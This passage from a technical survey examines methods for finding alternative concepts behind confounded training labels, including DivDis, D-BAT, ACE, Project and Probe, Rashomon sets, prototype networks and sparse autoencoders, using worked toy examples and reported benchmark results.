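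*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) showed that the two losses also suit different unlabeled data. It again used points in a square, labeled only in the two quarters where an up-down rule and a left-right rule agree. The existing classifier uses the up-down rule, and the intended concept is the left-right rule. The paper compared D-BAT with a version of DivDis that also trains its classifiers one after another.

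| Unlabeled points on which the rules disagree | D-BAT's new classifier | DivDis's new classifier |
|---|---|---|
| All | left-right | a diagonal, midway between the rules |
| Half | up-down, reversed | left-right |

DivDis makes the new classifier disagree with the old one on half of the unlabeled points. If the two concepts disagree on all of them, the new classifier has to draw a boundary through the middle, which gives a blend of the concepts. D-BAT pushes for disagreement on all the unlabeled points. If the concepts should agree on half of them, it can return a classifier that gets every training label wrong. On the same version of Dominoes, accuracy fell by as much as 30 percentage points as the disagreement rate moved away from each method's best value. Adjusting the strength of the penalty and the number of classifiers did not recover the lost accuracy.

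Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) later confirmed this in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. They tested DivDis and D-BAT on six fully confounded datasets, including three of photographs or text with natural imbalances, at disagreement rates from 10% to 100%. DivDis did best at 50% and D-BAT at 100%.

The paper's own method, ACE, requires only a lower bound on how often the concepts disagree. Suppose a user has 1,000 unlabeled pictures and expects two concepts to disagree on at least 10% of them. In the basic version, ACE finds the 50 pictures most likely to get "yes" from the first head and "no" from the second, and the 50 most likely to get the reverse. It then trains the heads to give those answers more confidently, and leaves the other 900 alone. ACE repeats this on each batch of training data, so small accidental differences between the heads can grow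 into separate concepts.

ACE beat the other methods at a true rate of 10% when the bound was 10%. With a bound of 50%, it beat them at true rates of 50% and above but did poorly at lower rates. Daniels and colleagues also ran all three methods on ordinary Waterbirds, which is not fully confounded. They gave both heads only the bird labels, and used test labels to decide which head to treat as the bird classifier and which as the background classifier.

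| Method | Bird, average | Bird, worst group | Background, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 51.1% | 63.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 33.1% | 68.7% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 67.7% | 72.9% |
| ACE, 50% bound | 92.8% | 70.9% | 90.7% |

DivDis and ACE perform similarly for someone who only wants a bird classifier. But a list of candidates needs a clean version of each concept, and ACE is much better at providing one. A background head that is right 73% of the time mixes the two concepts, and a person looking at its answers might not recognize what it has learned.

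ACE still depends on the lower bound, and a user who doesn't know the rival concept is unlikely to know how often it disagrees with the intended one. Daniels and colleagues suggest trying many bounds and keeping the highest one that doesn't raise the loss on held-out data much. This worked reasonably well on four image datasets, but they chose the cutoff for an acceptable increase in loss knowing the true rates, and they describe it as ad hoc.

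If the new data never separate the concepts, no choice of loss can help. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves a related result for methods that use labeled data from several environments, such as different hospitals, to find features that predict the label in all of them. If the spurious feature doesn't vary distinguishably between environments, it can be impossible to identify the stable features even with unlimited data. A user who lacks suitable pictures might generate them. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, by Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues, proposes using diffusion models, a type of image generator, to diversify a group of classifiers. But the generator has to be able to produce the missing combinations.

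### The tank demonstration

Aligned AI, where Armstrong works, tried to recover a second concept from the tank story. In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman fine-tuned a CLIP vision model to distinguish pictures of tanks on bright days from pictures of forests on dark days. It separated the training pictures perfectly. They then ran it on unlabeled pictures in which brightness and tanks were less closely correlated, and ranked a random sample of 30 by how confidently it classified them as tanks. At the "tank" end, more pictures lacked a tank than had one.

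The company's algorithm then produced a second classifier that also fit the original labels. To find out what it had learned, Leask and colleagues looked for the unlabeled pictures on which the two classifiers disagreed most strongly. They report that the two most extreme pictures were enough to show that one classifier relied on brightness and the other on tanks. The second classifier also sorted the unlabeled pictures correctly.

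A listing method should produce this result. A person sees two pictures, recognizes the two possible meanings and chooses one. But the post leaves out the algorithm, and a reader who asked for technical details was told they would appear in a forthcoming paper. Its evidence is rows of example pictures, with no accuracy figures, so it is hard to judge how reliable the method was or how many other hypotheses the algorithm might have produced.

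*CoinRun* (2023) presented an algorithm called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), and Armstrong, Gorman and others published the full method described above in 2025. It is unclear whether this is the algorithm used on the tanks. The published method's results show that this kind of approach can work on several datasets, though it did not always separate the concepts cleanly.

### Orthogonal directions in frozen embeddings

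Project and Probe produces alternatives without any unlabeled data, and it keeps the pretrained network frozen. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Project and Probe*, designed it for a user with plenty of labels from one setting and only a few from another, such as a new hospital. It has four steps:

1. Compute the frozen embedding f(x) of every example, a vector of D numbers (1,024, for instance).
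2. Find the direction Π₁ that best predicts the original labels.
3. Find the direction Π₂ that best predicts the same labels while being orthogonal (at right angles) to Π₁. Continue in this way, keeping each new direction orthogonal to all the earlier ones, until there are d directions.
4. Describe each example from the new setting by its d scores along these directions, and fit a small linear head to the few new labels.

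The benefit comes from having fewer weights to fit. With M new labels, Chen and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the head's error exceeds that of the best possible linear rule by at most about

‖(I − Π_d)w*‖ + (√d + B√log(1/δ)) / √M.

Here w* is the best linear rule for the new setting, Π_d is projection onto the d directions, and B is a limit on the size of the loss. The bound omits constant factors, so it is useful for predicting trends but not exact values.

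The expression before the plus sign is the bias, the length of the part of w* that lies outside the chosen directions. More labels cannot remove this error if the procedure dropped a direction that the intended concept needs. The remaining expression is the variance, the error from fitting weights to a small sample. With 16 labels, its √d/√M part is 0.25 for one direction, 1 for 16 directions and 8 for all 1,024. Adding directions lowers the bias and raises the variance. Choosing them at random lowers the bias slowly, multiplying it by √(1 − d/D), which is a reduction of less than 1% for 16 directions out of 1,024.

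With one labeled example per category from the new setting, Project and Probe scored 91.2% on the Living17 animal photographs, compared with 87.1% for an ordinary linear head on the full embedding. On a harder set of satellite images, the scores were 20.2% and 17.5%. Project and Probe needed more directions when the new data were mostly birds on the "wrong" background, as the bound predicts. Chen and colleagues chose the number of directions using further labeled examples from the new setting, which a user with an ambiguous dataset may not have.

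The directions don't always correspond to candidate concepts, even though each one predicts the labels and is orthogonal to the others. For example, suppose an embedding has two numbers. A square adds (1, 0) to the embedding and a circle subtracts it, while red adds (0.6, 0.8) and blue subtracts it, so the directions for shape and color are about 53 degrees apart. All the labeled examples are red squares ("yes") or blue circles ("no"), so both attributes always match the label. Random noise is equally large in every direction.

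Red squares then have an average embedding of (1.6, 0.8), and blue circles have (−1.6, −0.8). With equal noise, the best separating direction runs from one average to the other. It is (0.894, 0.447), the normalized sum of the shape and color directions. The only direction orthogonal to it is (−0.447, 0.894), which is proportional to color minus shape.

| Object | Average embedding | Score along Π₁ | Score along Π₂ |
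|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.79 | 0 |
| Blue circle | (−1.6, −0.8) | −1.79 | 0 |
| Red circle | (−0.4, 0.8) | 0 | 0.89 |
| Blue square | (0.4, −0.8) | 0 | −0.89 |

Π₁ and Π₂ are orthogonal, but neither represents "red" or "square" on its own, so orthogonal directions are not the same as distinct concepts. Π₁ blends the two and cannot classify objects that have only one of the properties. Π₂ has no training signal because color and shape cancel on every labeled example, so a classifier using it alone would do no better than chance on the labels.

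Together, the two directions still contain both concepts. The shape direction equals 0.894 Π₁ − 0.447 Π₂, and the color direction equals 0.894 Π₁ + 0.447 Π₂. If the best rule for the new setting points along shape, keeping only Π₁ leaves a bias term of 0.447, and keeping both leaves none. A head fitted to a few labeled red circles could find the right combination. Project and Probe can therefore adapt to a new setting from a few labels, as it was designed to, even though a user who printed its directions would not learn what the labels might mean.

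Equal noise is an unfavorable case. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 horizontally and 2 vertically, the best direction becomes (0.99, 0.12), which classifies red circles and blue squares by shape. The orthogonal direction classifies them by color and gets about 62% of the training labels right. The directions roughly match the two concepts here only because of how the noise happens to be distributed in the embedding, which depends on the pretrained network.

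DivDis doesn't have this problem, because it compares the heads' predictions rather than their weights. If all four kinds of object are equally common in the unlabeled data, a shape head and a color head make independent predictions even though their weight vectors are only 53 degrees apart.

### What determines which alternative appears second?

Independent answers do not guarantee recognizable concepts either. With the sixteen objects described by +1 and −1 for each attribute, as before, one linear head could have weights of 1 on color, 1 on shape and 0.5 on size, and another could have the same weights except for −0.5 on size. Both fit all four labels. On red circles and blue squares, color and shape cancel, so the first head answers "yes" to the large objects and the second answers "yes" to the small ones. Their answers across the sixteen objects are independent, so their mutual information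 is zero, as it is for "red" and "square". Daniels and colleagues say a basic limitation of their method is that heads can learn to disagree based on unrelated features.

Benoit and colleagues prove more generally that for any n unlabeled inputs, there is a set of 2n − 1 classifiers such that any two agree on at most half of the inputs and none classifies more than half correctly. With 1,000 pictures, a user could have 1,999 very different classifiers, none of them useful. Methods like DivDis find meaningful alternatives in practice because a network's architecture and pretraining make some rules much easier to learn than others, which narrows down the possibilities.

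Benoit and colleagues ran DivDis and D-BAT with a range of architectures and pretraining methods on fully confounded Waterbirds and on Office-Home, which contains images of everyday objects in different visual styles. The second-best network was 10 to 20 percentage points less accurate than the best. No network was best on both datasets, and ImageNet accuracy was a poor predictor of which would do well.

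Another of their experiments shows the cause more directly. They divided the ten object classes in a set of small photographs into two groups of five and used this division as the intended concept. They also took two other divisions of the photographs, one that a simple fully connected network learns easily and one that a ResNet learns easily. They trained only on photographs where all three divisions agreed. They then ran D-BAT with two sets of unlabeled photographs. In each set, the intended concept always contradicted one of the rival divisions and was unrelated to the other.

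| Rival that the intended concept always contradicts | Fully connected network | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| The one that the fully connected network learns easily | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| The one that the ResNet learns easily | 55.4% | 77.0% |

The labels were the same in all four cases. Each network's first classifier followed the division that the network learned most easily, and D-BAT trained the second to contradict the first. The second classifier came close to the intended concept only if that concept was the opposite of the first classifier's rule on the unlabeled photographs. Otherwise its accuracy was only a little above chance. A user who switched networks would therefore get a different second candidate from the same labels. Benoit and colleagues ran this test only with D-BAT, though they expect DivDis to behave similarly.

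Asking for more candidates did not solve the problem. On fully confounded Waterbirds, with the second-best network for each method, the best classifier's worst-group accuracy was:

| Number of classifiers | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-BAT | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% |
| DivDis | 49.4% | 51.7% | 49.6% | 48.4% |

Results on Office-Home also showed no meaningful gain, and DivDis got worse with as many as 64 heads. These figures measure whether any classifier came closer to the intended concept, not how many different concepts the classifiers covered. Extra classifiers might be more useful on a dataset with five obvious candidate concepts than on Waterbirds, which has only two. But they should still have helped on Waterbirds when neither of the first two classifiers used the bird, and they did not. In Lee and colleagues' toy example, twenty heads covered every straight line,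 but the data had only two dimensions, while an embedding has hundreds or thousands.

Frozen features can make variety even harder to obtain. In *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024) trained groups of five classifiers on ImageNet, changing only the last two layers of a pretrained network. On slightly corrupted pictures, groups trained with D-BAT's loss or with DivDis gave an average of 1.04 different answers per picture, where 1 means that all five agree. Groups that differed only in their random starting points gave 1.09, so the diversity losses did not increase disagreement. ImageNet has more than a million labeled images and is much less ambiguous than a small confounded dataset, which may explain part of this result.

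Rubinstein and colleagues' own method makes classifiers disagree on labeled pictures that the classifiers find hard. In one configuration, it raised the average number of different answers to 5.00, the maximum, but it did the same on uncorrupted pictures. Because the classifiers disagreed on every picture, their disagreement could not show a person which pictures were ambiguous.

More recent work has not removed the dependence on the network. Daniels and colleagues used a ResNet-50 for all their image datasets and two heads in every experiment, so ACE's results do not test Benoit and colleagues' findings about architecture or the number of classifiers. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) looks for a general way to learn more varied features from existing data, without outside information. Its iterative process found more diverse features in a case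 where a network would otherwise rely on only the simplest one. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single, deliberately extreme case.

For the tank photographs, the second candidate could easily be something other than "tank". A network might learn brightness most easily, then the color of the leaves, then the length of the shadows. All of these could match the labels if the photographer took the tank pictures on the same few afternoons. A person who saw only the "bright" and "green leaves" classifiers would correctly reject both, but would still not have a tank classifier.

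## When many classifiers fit equally well, which of them stand for different concepts?

DivDis and D-BAT return a few classifiers, and which ones depends on the network. An older line of work starts from every classifier that fits. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman retrained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting points. As Hsu and Calmon recount in *Rashomon Capacity* (2022), he found 32 distinct solutions, each giving a different picture of the data with about the same error. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four characters give entirely different accounts of the same crimes.

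The Rashomon set contains all models of a given class whose loss is within a small tolerance of the best. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, write it as

{ f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + tolerance },

where F is the class of models, L is the loss on the training data and f̂ is the model with the lowest loss. DivDis in effect draws two members of this set and makes their answers as independent as it can.

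If a linear head can express the intended concept and fits the labels, it is easy to include in the set by making the tolerance wide enough. But the set is usually infinite, and most of its members are nearly identical, so someone still has to work out which ones represent different concepts.

### Measuring disagreement

Predictive multiplicity is disagreement among members of a Rashomon set on individual inputs. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) introduced two measures of it. Both compare the set with a baseline classifier, normally the one someone would otherwise have deployed.

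- **Ambiguity** is the share of inputs on which at least one member of the set contradicts the baseline.
- **Discrepancy** is the largest share of inputs on which any single member contradicts the baseline.

Their example has 100 points, 25 at each corner of a square. Two opposite corners are labeled "yes" and the other two "no". No straight line separates them, so even the best linear classifier gets one corner wrong, and there are four ways to do that. Any two of these classifiers disagree on two corners, so the discrepancy is 50%. At every corner, at least one classifier contradicts the baseline, so the ambiguity is 100%.

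Marx and colleagues also measured both on COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. One linear classifier was only 1% less accurate than the best one, yet gave the opposite prediction for more than 17% of people. For 44% of people, the prediction depended on which competing classifier someone chose.

These figures come from the training data, where the ambiguity that matters for a small confounded dataset does not appear. Marx and colleagues prove that discrepancy is at most twice the baseline's error rate plus the tolerance. "Tank" and "sunny" both get every training photograph right, so with zero tolerance the bound is zero. Detecting the ambiguity requires applying the measures to unlabeled inputs. Over all sixteen objects from the first section, "red" and "square" have an ambiguity and a discrepancy of 50%. If the class includes all possible concepts, both measures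 rise to 75%, because a concept that fits the labels can then classify each unlabeled object either way.

Discrepancy is more useful than ambiguity for finding rival concepts because it counts only the disagreement that a single classifier produces. Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, show how much the two measures can differ. They copied a classifier by training a second one on its answers, then made 5,000 slightly altered versions of the copy at each of several strengths of alteration. One task was to predict from census data whether a person had stayed in the same home for a year. With the mildest alterations, ambiguity was between 40% and 100%, while discrepancy stayed close to zero. Where ambiguity reached 100%, for every person at least one version contradicted the unaltered copy, but no single version differed from it on more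 than a few people. Someone who looked only at ambiguity might have suspected a rival concept, although the sampled versions contained none.

Both measures count decisions and ignore how confident the models are. Hsu and Calmon point out that two models with "yes" probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 hardly disagree, although their decisions are opposite. Their alternative, Rashomon capacity, measures the spread of the probabilities themselves. For an input x and a classification task with c classes, it is

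2^C, where C = max over P of min over q of E[KL(h(x) ‖ q)].

Here h(x) is the list of class probabilities that model h gives to x, P is a way of weighting the models, and E is the average under those weights. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The inner minimum finds the central distribution q that is closest on average to the models' outputs, and the outer maximum chooses the weights that make the outputs as spread out as possible. The result runs from 1, when all models give identical probabilities, to c, when each class has a model that is certain of it. With two models and two classes:

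| "Yes" probabilities | Capacity of the probabilities | Capacity of the decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49 and 0.51 | 1.0002 | 2 |
| 0.10 and 0.90 | 1.44 | 2 |
| 0 and 1 | 2 | 2 |

The middle row shows a drawback that Hsu and Calmon acknowledge: capacity can look small when models disagree substantially.

Hsu and Calmon also prove that, for any one input, at most c models account for the whole capacity, however large the Rashomon set is. Two models are enough for a yes-or-no question, but a different input may need a different two. For whole datasets, they added models one at a time, choosing the one that most increased the average capacity. On COMPAS, ten models reproduced the distribution of capacity found with 163. A short list of models can therefore represent a Rashomon set, but this procedure selects for spread in the scores and does not favor models that a person could recognize as "tank"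 or "sunny".

The number of models in a set is also a poor guide to how much they disagree. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks, varying one source of randomness at a time. Varying the starting weights often left fewer networks within the tolerance than varying the order of the training data did, but those networks disagreed more. Some networks also gave the same prediction while relying on different features, as bird and background classifiers do on matched pictures.

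### The exact set for a linear head

For most neural networks, nobody can describe the whole Rashomon set, and any measure based on a sample of models is an underestimate. Linear heads are an exception. Suppose the examples are vectors x₁ to xₙ with labels y of +1 or −1, and training minimizes the regularized squared loss

L(v) = (1/2n) Σᵢ (v · xᵢ − yᵢ)² + (λ/2)‖v‖²

over heads v. The λ term, the regularizer, penalizes large weights. Let w be the best head and ε the tolerance.

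1. The loss is quadratic, so its curvature is the same everywhere. It is the matrix H = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ + λI, where I is the identity matrix.
2. The slope of the loss is zero at w. For any other head, therefore, L(v) = L(w) + ½(v − w)ᵀH(v − w), with no approximation.
3. The Rashomon set consists of the heads for which (v − w)ᵀH(v − w) ≤ 2ε. This is an ellipsoid centered on w. It is long in directions of low curvature, where changing the weights barely affects the loss.
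4. The score of head v at input x is w · x + d · x, where d = v − w. Writing u = H^(1/2)d turns the ellipsoid into a ball of radius √(2ε), and d · x becomes u · H^(−1/2)x. This is largest when u points the same way as H^(−1/2)x, which gives √(2ε) times the length of that vector, or √(2ε xᵀH⁻¹x).

Across the whole set, the score at x therefore ranges over

w · x ± √(2ε xᵀH⁻¹x).

Semenova and colleagues had already shown that the set is an ellipsoid for this kind of regression. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) defines the viable prediction range as the interval from the lowest to the highest prediction.

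Suppose the training set contains a red square at (1, 1) labeled +1 and a blue circle at (−1, −1) labeled −1. The first coordinate is color and the second is shape. With λ = 0.1, the curvature matrix has 1.1 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere. Its curvature is 2.1 along (1, 1), which the examples constrain, and only 0.1 along (1, −1), which only the regularizer constrains. The best head has a weight of 0.476 on each coordinate.

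With ε = 0.01, the best head gives a red square a score of 0.95, and xᵀH⁻¹x is 2/2.1 = 0.95, so the range is 0.95 ± 0.14, or about 0.81 to 1.09. Every head in the set therefore classifies it as a "yes". For a red circle at (1, −1), the best head gives 0 and xᵀH⁻¹x is 2/0.1 = 20, so the range is about −0.63 to 0.63. The head at the top of that range has weights of 0.79 on color and 0.16 on shape, and the head at the bottom has the same weights swapped. Across the four combinations of color and shape, the first head sorts by color and the second by shape. The formula therefore gives both candidate concepts from two labels and no unlabeled data.

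### Where the range confuses novelty with ambiguity

This success depends on there being only two coordinates. Suppose the embedding also records how shiny an object is, and both training objects had a shininess of zero. The best head still gives a very shiny red square, at (1, 1, 3), a score of 0.95. But xᵀH⁻¹x is now 0.95 + 9/0.1 = 90.95, so the range widens to about −0.40 to 2.30. The head at the bottom of the range has weights of 0.47, 0.47 and −0.44. It classifies the square as "no" because it gives a negative weight to shininess, which the labels contain no information about.

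The red circle's range is wide because two properties each matched the labels, which leaves a real choice between them, while the shiny square's range is wide only because the object is new. The formula gives both a wide range because the curvature is 0.1 both along (1, −1) and along the third coordinate. For example, an object at (0, 0, 1.41), with neutral color and shape and some shine, has exactly the same range as the red circle.

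Real embeddings make this much worse. Twenty labeled examples can constrain at most 20 directions, so in an embedding of 768 numbers, only the regularizer limits the weights in at least 748 directions. If the part of an input that lies in those directions has length r, it adds 2εr²/λ under the square root. The width of the range therefore depends on ε and λ, which the user chose, and on how far the input is from anything in the training set. Almost any new photograph will have a sizable part outside the 20 directions, so with a small λ almost all of them will look undecided.

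Small datasets also need a larger tolerance. Hsu and Calmon note that the uncertainty in a measured loss usually shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples used to measure it. Ignoring constants, that is about 0.22 for 20 examples. A tolerance of 0.22 instead of 0.01 would make every range nearly five times as wide.

The same confusion appears in a method for whole networks. *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles* (Madras, Atwood and D'Amour, 2019) finds the low-curvature directions, in which a trained network's weights can move without much changing the training loss, and scores each new input by how strongly its prediction depends on them. For a linear head, the score is the length of x's component in those directions. It is 0 for the ordinary red square, 1.41 for the red circle and 3 for the shiny red square, so the object that is merely new scores highest.

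Madras and colleagues designed the score to find predictions that the training data do not determine, and it does so reasonably well. On four tabular datasets, its correlation with the actual spread in predictions across 20 separately trained networks was between 0.50 and 0.87. They use the same score to detect unfamiliar inputs, detect spurious features and choose examples to label. This makes it convenient as a general warning, but it does not show whether two concepts give different labels for a picture or the picture is just unlike the training pictures.

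What separates the two cases is a limit on which directions a head may use. If only color and shape count as possible meanings, the weight on shininess has to be zero, and the ranges become:

| Object | All linear heads | Heads that use only color and shape |
|---|---|---|
| Red square (1, 1, 0) | 0.81 to 1.09 | 0.81 to 1.09 |
| Red circle (1, −1, 0) | −0.63 to 0.63 | −0.63 to 0.63 |
| Shiny red square (1, 1, 3) | −0.40 to 2.30 | 0.81 to 1.09 |

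The red circle is still ambiguous, but the shiny square no longer is, although a separate novelty detector can still flag it as unusual. The limit causes an error if the labeler meant "matte red squares", because the restricted set gives a confident "yes" for the shiny square when the answer should be "no". Choosing the directions therefore requires a judgment about what the labels could mean, which H does not determine.

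The tolerance can also exclude heads that a person would want to see. The best head that uses color alone has a weight of 0.91, and its loss is 0.022 above the minimum, more than twice the tolerance of ε = 0.01. So the full set at this tolerance leaves out the pure "red" and pure "square" heads but includes heads with an arbitrary weight on shininess. A listing method works better if it fits each candidate using only that candidate's directions and checks whether it reproduces the labels, rather than requiring its loss to be close to the minimum.

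### Searching the set for classifiers that people can read

Prototype networks are one way to get meaningful directions for images. They compare parts of a picture with learned prototypes, which are features taken from patches of training pictures, and a linear layer turns the similarities into a decision. A person can see what each input to that layer means, because it measures how much some part of the picture resembles a training patch, such as a wing or a piece of sky.

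In *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025) computed a Rashomon set for that last layer. They trained one prototype network, fixed everything below the last layer, and approximated the loss near its minimum by a quadratic, which makes the set an ellipsoid of the same form as the one above. They also let each prototype count only in favor of its own class. For a network with ten prototypes for each of 200 classes, this restriction cuts the last layer from 400,000 weights to 2,000.

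An ellipsoid is easy to edit. To remove a prototype, the program takes the slice where that prototype's weight is zero. If the slice is empty, every classifier in the set uses the prototype, and the program tells the user. Otherwise, the remaining weights adjust to compensate. In one case, removing a prototype roughly doubled the weight on another that looked fairly different.

Donnelly and colleagues tested whether people could use this to remove a spurious feature. In a dataset of pictures of 200 bird species, they added a colored square to every training picture of the first 100 species, with a different color for each. For those species, the square and the bird both fit the labels. The network learned prototypes that responded to the squares, and 31 people recruited online went through the prototypes and deleted the ones that focused entirely on a square. Each person removed 81 on average,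 which took about 34 minutes, including about two minutes of computing. Validation accuracy fell by an average of 0.5 percentage points, compared with 6.4 points when the deleted prototypes' weights were set to zero without adjusting the others. An earlier method that retrains the network took about 94 minutes of computing.

In this study, people chose between concepts in a Rashomon set without labeling any new pictures. But they knew they were looking for colored squares, so the study does not show whether they would have noticed a spurious feature nobody had told them about, such as the weather behind a tank.

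In a second case, the available directions were inadequate. Donnelly and colleagues examined a network that sorts skin lesions into seven categories, and judged that 10 of its 21 prototypes either ignored the lesion or duplicated another prototype. They removed nine, and accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.0%. The program reported that the tenth could not be removed. When they forced its removal and repeated the other deletions, accuracy fell to 57.9%. The tenth prototype seemed unrelated to the lesion, but the remaining prototypes could not replace whatever information it carried. The program can add prototypes from random patches of the training pictures, but these still come from the same network's features.

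*CASHomon Sets* (Ewald, Binder and colleagues, 2026) widens the search by combining different types of model in one Rashomon set, including decision trees, linear models, support vector machines and neural networks. It considers 8,000 settings for each type. Training all of them would be slow, so the algorithm trains some, predicts how well the rest would do, and focuses its training where it is least sure whether a model falls within 5% of the best. Averaged over nine datasets, it identified the members of the set more accurately than the alternatives tested.

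On the COMPAS data, the set included models of every type, and they relied on different features. In most decision trees from an existing Rashomon method, one feature, based on a person's prior offenses, had either almost no importance or nearly the maximum. In most models in the mixed set, its importance was between 0.25 and 0.6 of the maximum. Looking only at the trees would have given a misleading idea of what a good classifier of these data must use.

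The method is not designed to find readable models, so a user who wants them has to restrict the model types in advance, which may leave no models that perform well enough. On datasets about breast cancer and cars, decision trees did not perform well enough to enter the set. All nine datasets were tables with named columns, so they did not test the part of the problem that is hardest for photographs.

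Readable features do not remove the disagreement either. *Rashomon in the Streets* (Spieker, Betten et al., 2025) described driving scenes by named relations between objects, such as "close" or "far", and trained classifiers to explain a car's actions. All 100 of its tree-based models performed within 2% of one another but disagreed significantly about which relations mattered.

Dropout sampling aims for speed rather than readability. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) starts from one trained network, multiplies its weights by random noise, and keeps the altered network if the loss stays within the tolerance. On six tabular datasets, this method produced models 29 to 306 times faster than retraining and revealed more disagreement at the same loss. It also works on images. Versions of a person detector drew noticeably different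 boxes around people in photographs, although their average precision was within 0.5% of the original's.

The paper warns that in very large model classes the method may find only models close to the original. In the shiny square example, the best head has a weight of zero on shininess, and multiplying zero by noise leaves it at zero, so dropout never produces the head that rejects the shiny square. That is an advantage here, but a real embedding usually spreads each concept over many numbers, and changing the weights on those numbers separately moves the head in directions that have no particular meaning. If the original classifier ignores the intended concept, rescaling its weights is also unlikely to produce a classifier that uses it.

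### Frozen features remain mostly untested

None of these experiments trained a linear head on the frozen features of a general pretrained model with a few labels, which is the setup this approach to ambiguity needs. Donnelly and colleagues used the closest method. They froze the network and studied only the last layer, but they had first trained the network on thousands of labeled pictures from the same task. Ewald and colleagues used no pretrained features.

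*Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) reports the nearest test on large pretrained models. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate fine-tuned language models many times, grouped those that performed almost equally well, and used the groups to flag doubtful predictions for a human to check. The groups let far fewer wrong predictions through than a single model did, but sent moderately more cases for checking. Because fine-tuning changed the pretrained weights, the result does not show which concepts the original features contained. They also stress that models can agree and all be wrong, which is likely on fully confounded data.

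There seems to be no published study of the Rashomon set of linear heads on frozen CLIP-style features, even though the calculation takes little compute. For 768-dimensional features and two classes, H is a 768-by-768 matrix that an ordinary laptop can invert in well under a second. Such a study would also need a set of directions that people can name. These could come from prototypes or from a sparse autoencoder, whose features do not depend on the ambiguous labels.

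## Can sparse autoencoder features show what a classifier may have learned?

A single number in an embedding usually responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to name. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that rewrites an embedding as a few active features from a large dictionary. Many of those features respond to one recognizable thing, such as blue sky or tree bark, and the SAE learns them without labels. Someone could run the embeddings of the tank photographs through an SAE, look for features that are active on every "tank" picture and inactive on the rest, and have a person or a language model name each one.

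### How a top-k SAE works

Neural networks seem to represent more concepts than their embeddings have numbers. According to the superposition hypothesis, each concept has its own direction in the embedding, these directions are not all at right angles, and any one input involves only a few of them. An SAE tries to recover the directions. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the equations for the widely used top-k version. For an embedding x, it computes

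z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc))

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

- The encoder W_enc has one row of weights per feature, and produces a score for each. There are usually many more features than numbers in x.
- TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. ReLU then sets any negative score to zero, so z has at most k active features.
- The decoder W_dec has one column per feature, which is that feature's direction in the embedding. The reconstruction x̂ adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its activation.
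- b_pre, b_enc and b_dec are constants that the SAE also learns.

Training minimizes the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖². An older version replaces the TopK step with a penalty on the sum of the activations.

In the two-number embedding from the discussion of Project and Probe, "square" pointed along (1, 0) and "red" along (0.6, 0.8), with "circle" and "blue" as their opposites. Suppose an SAE has learned these four directions, with k = 2 and all constants at zero. Its encoder weights are (1, −0.75) for square and (0, 1.25) for red, and the negatives of these for circle and blue. A red circle, at (−0.4, 0.8), scores −1 for square, 1 for circle, 1 for red and −1 for blue. TopK keeps circle and red, and the decoder adds (−1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) to recover exactly (−0.4, 0.8). On the labeled red squares and blue circles, "square" and "red" each match every label, so the SAE gives them as two separate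 candidates, whereas Project and Probe's best direction blended them.

Training an SAE only on red squares and blue circles would not push it to learn those four features. A single "red square" feature along (1.6, 0.8) reconstructs every positive example. The older penalty is also lower for this feature, because its activation is 1.79, while two separate features would have activations totaling 2. The SAE therefore needs training data in which the concepts vary separately, much as DivDis needs suitable unlabeled pictures. For a small confounded dataset, that means using an SAE trained on broader data.

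### From features to named hypotheses

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents HypotheSAEs, a complete listing procedure for text. Given labeled texts, such as headlines with their click counts, it proposes properties that predict the label.

1. **Encode.** Train an SAE on embeddings of the texts and record which features are active in each. The dictionaries in the experiments had roughly a thousand features.
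2. **Select.** Predict the label from the features with a lasso regression, which penalizes the sum of the absolute weights and so sets most of them to exactly zero. Adjust the penalty until the desired number of features, such as 20, remains.
3. **Name.** Show a language model ten texts that activate a feature strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and ask what distinguishes them. Repeat this to get three names, and keep the one that best predicts the feature's activity on 200 sampled texts.
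4. **Check.** Have a language model apply the name to held-out texts, and test whether the name still predicts the label.

The last step ignores the feature and uses only its name, which may describe the feature badly. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how much this can cost. Let S be the difference in the average label (on a scale from 0 to 1) between texts that have a property and texts that lack it. Then

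|S(name) − S(feature)| ≤ (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(P(name absent), P(feature inactive)),

where precision and recall measure how well the name and the feature agree. Suppose a feature is active in 5% of headlines and S is 0.30. If the name has precision and recall of 0.9, the right side is 0.1/0.95, or about 0.11, so S for the name is at least 0.19. At a precision of 0.6 the bound would be 0.42, and the name might predict nothing.

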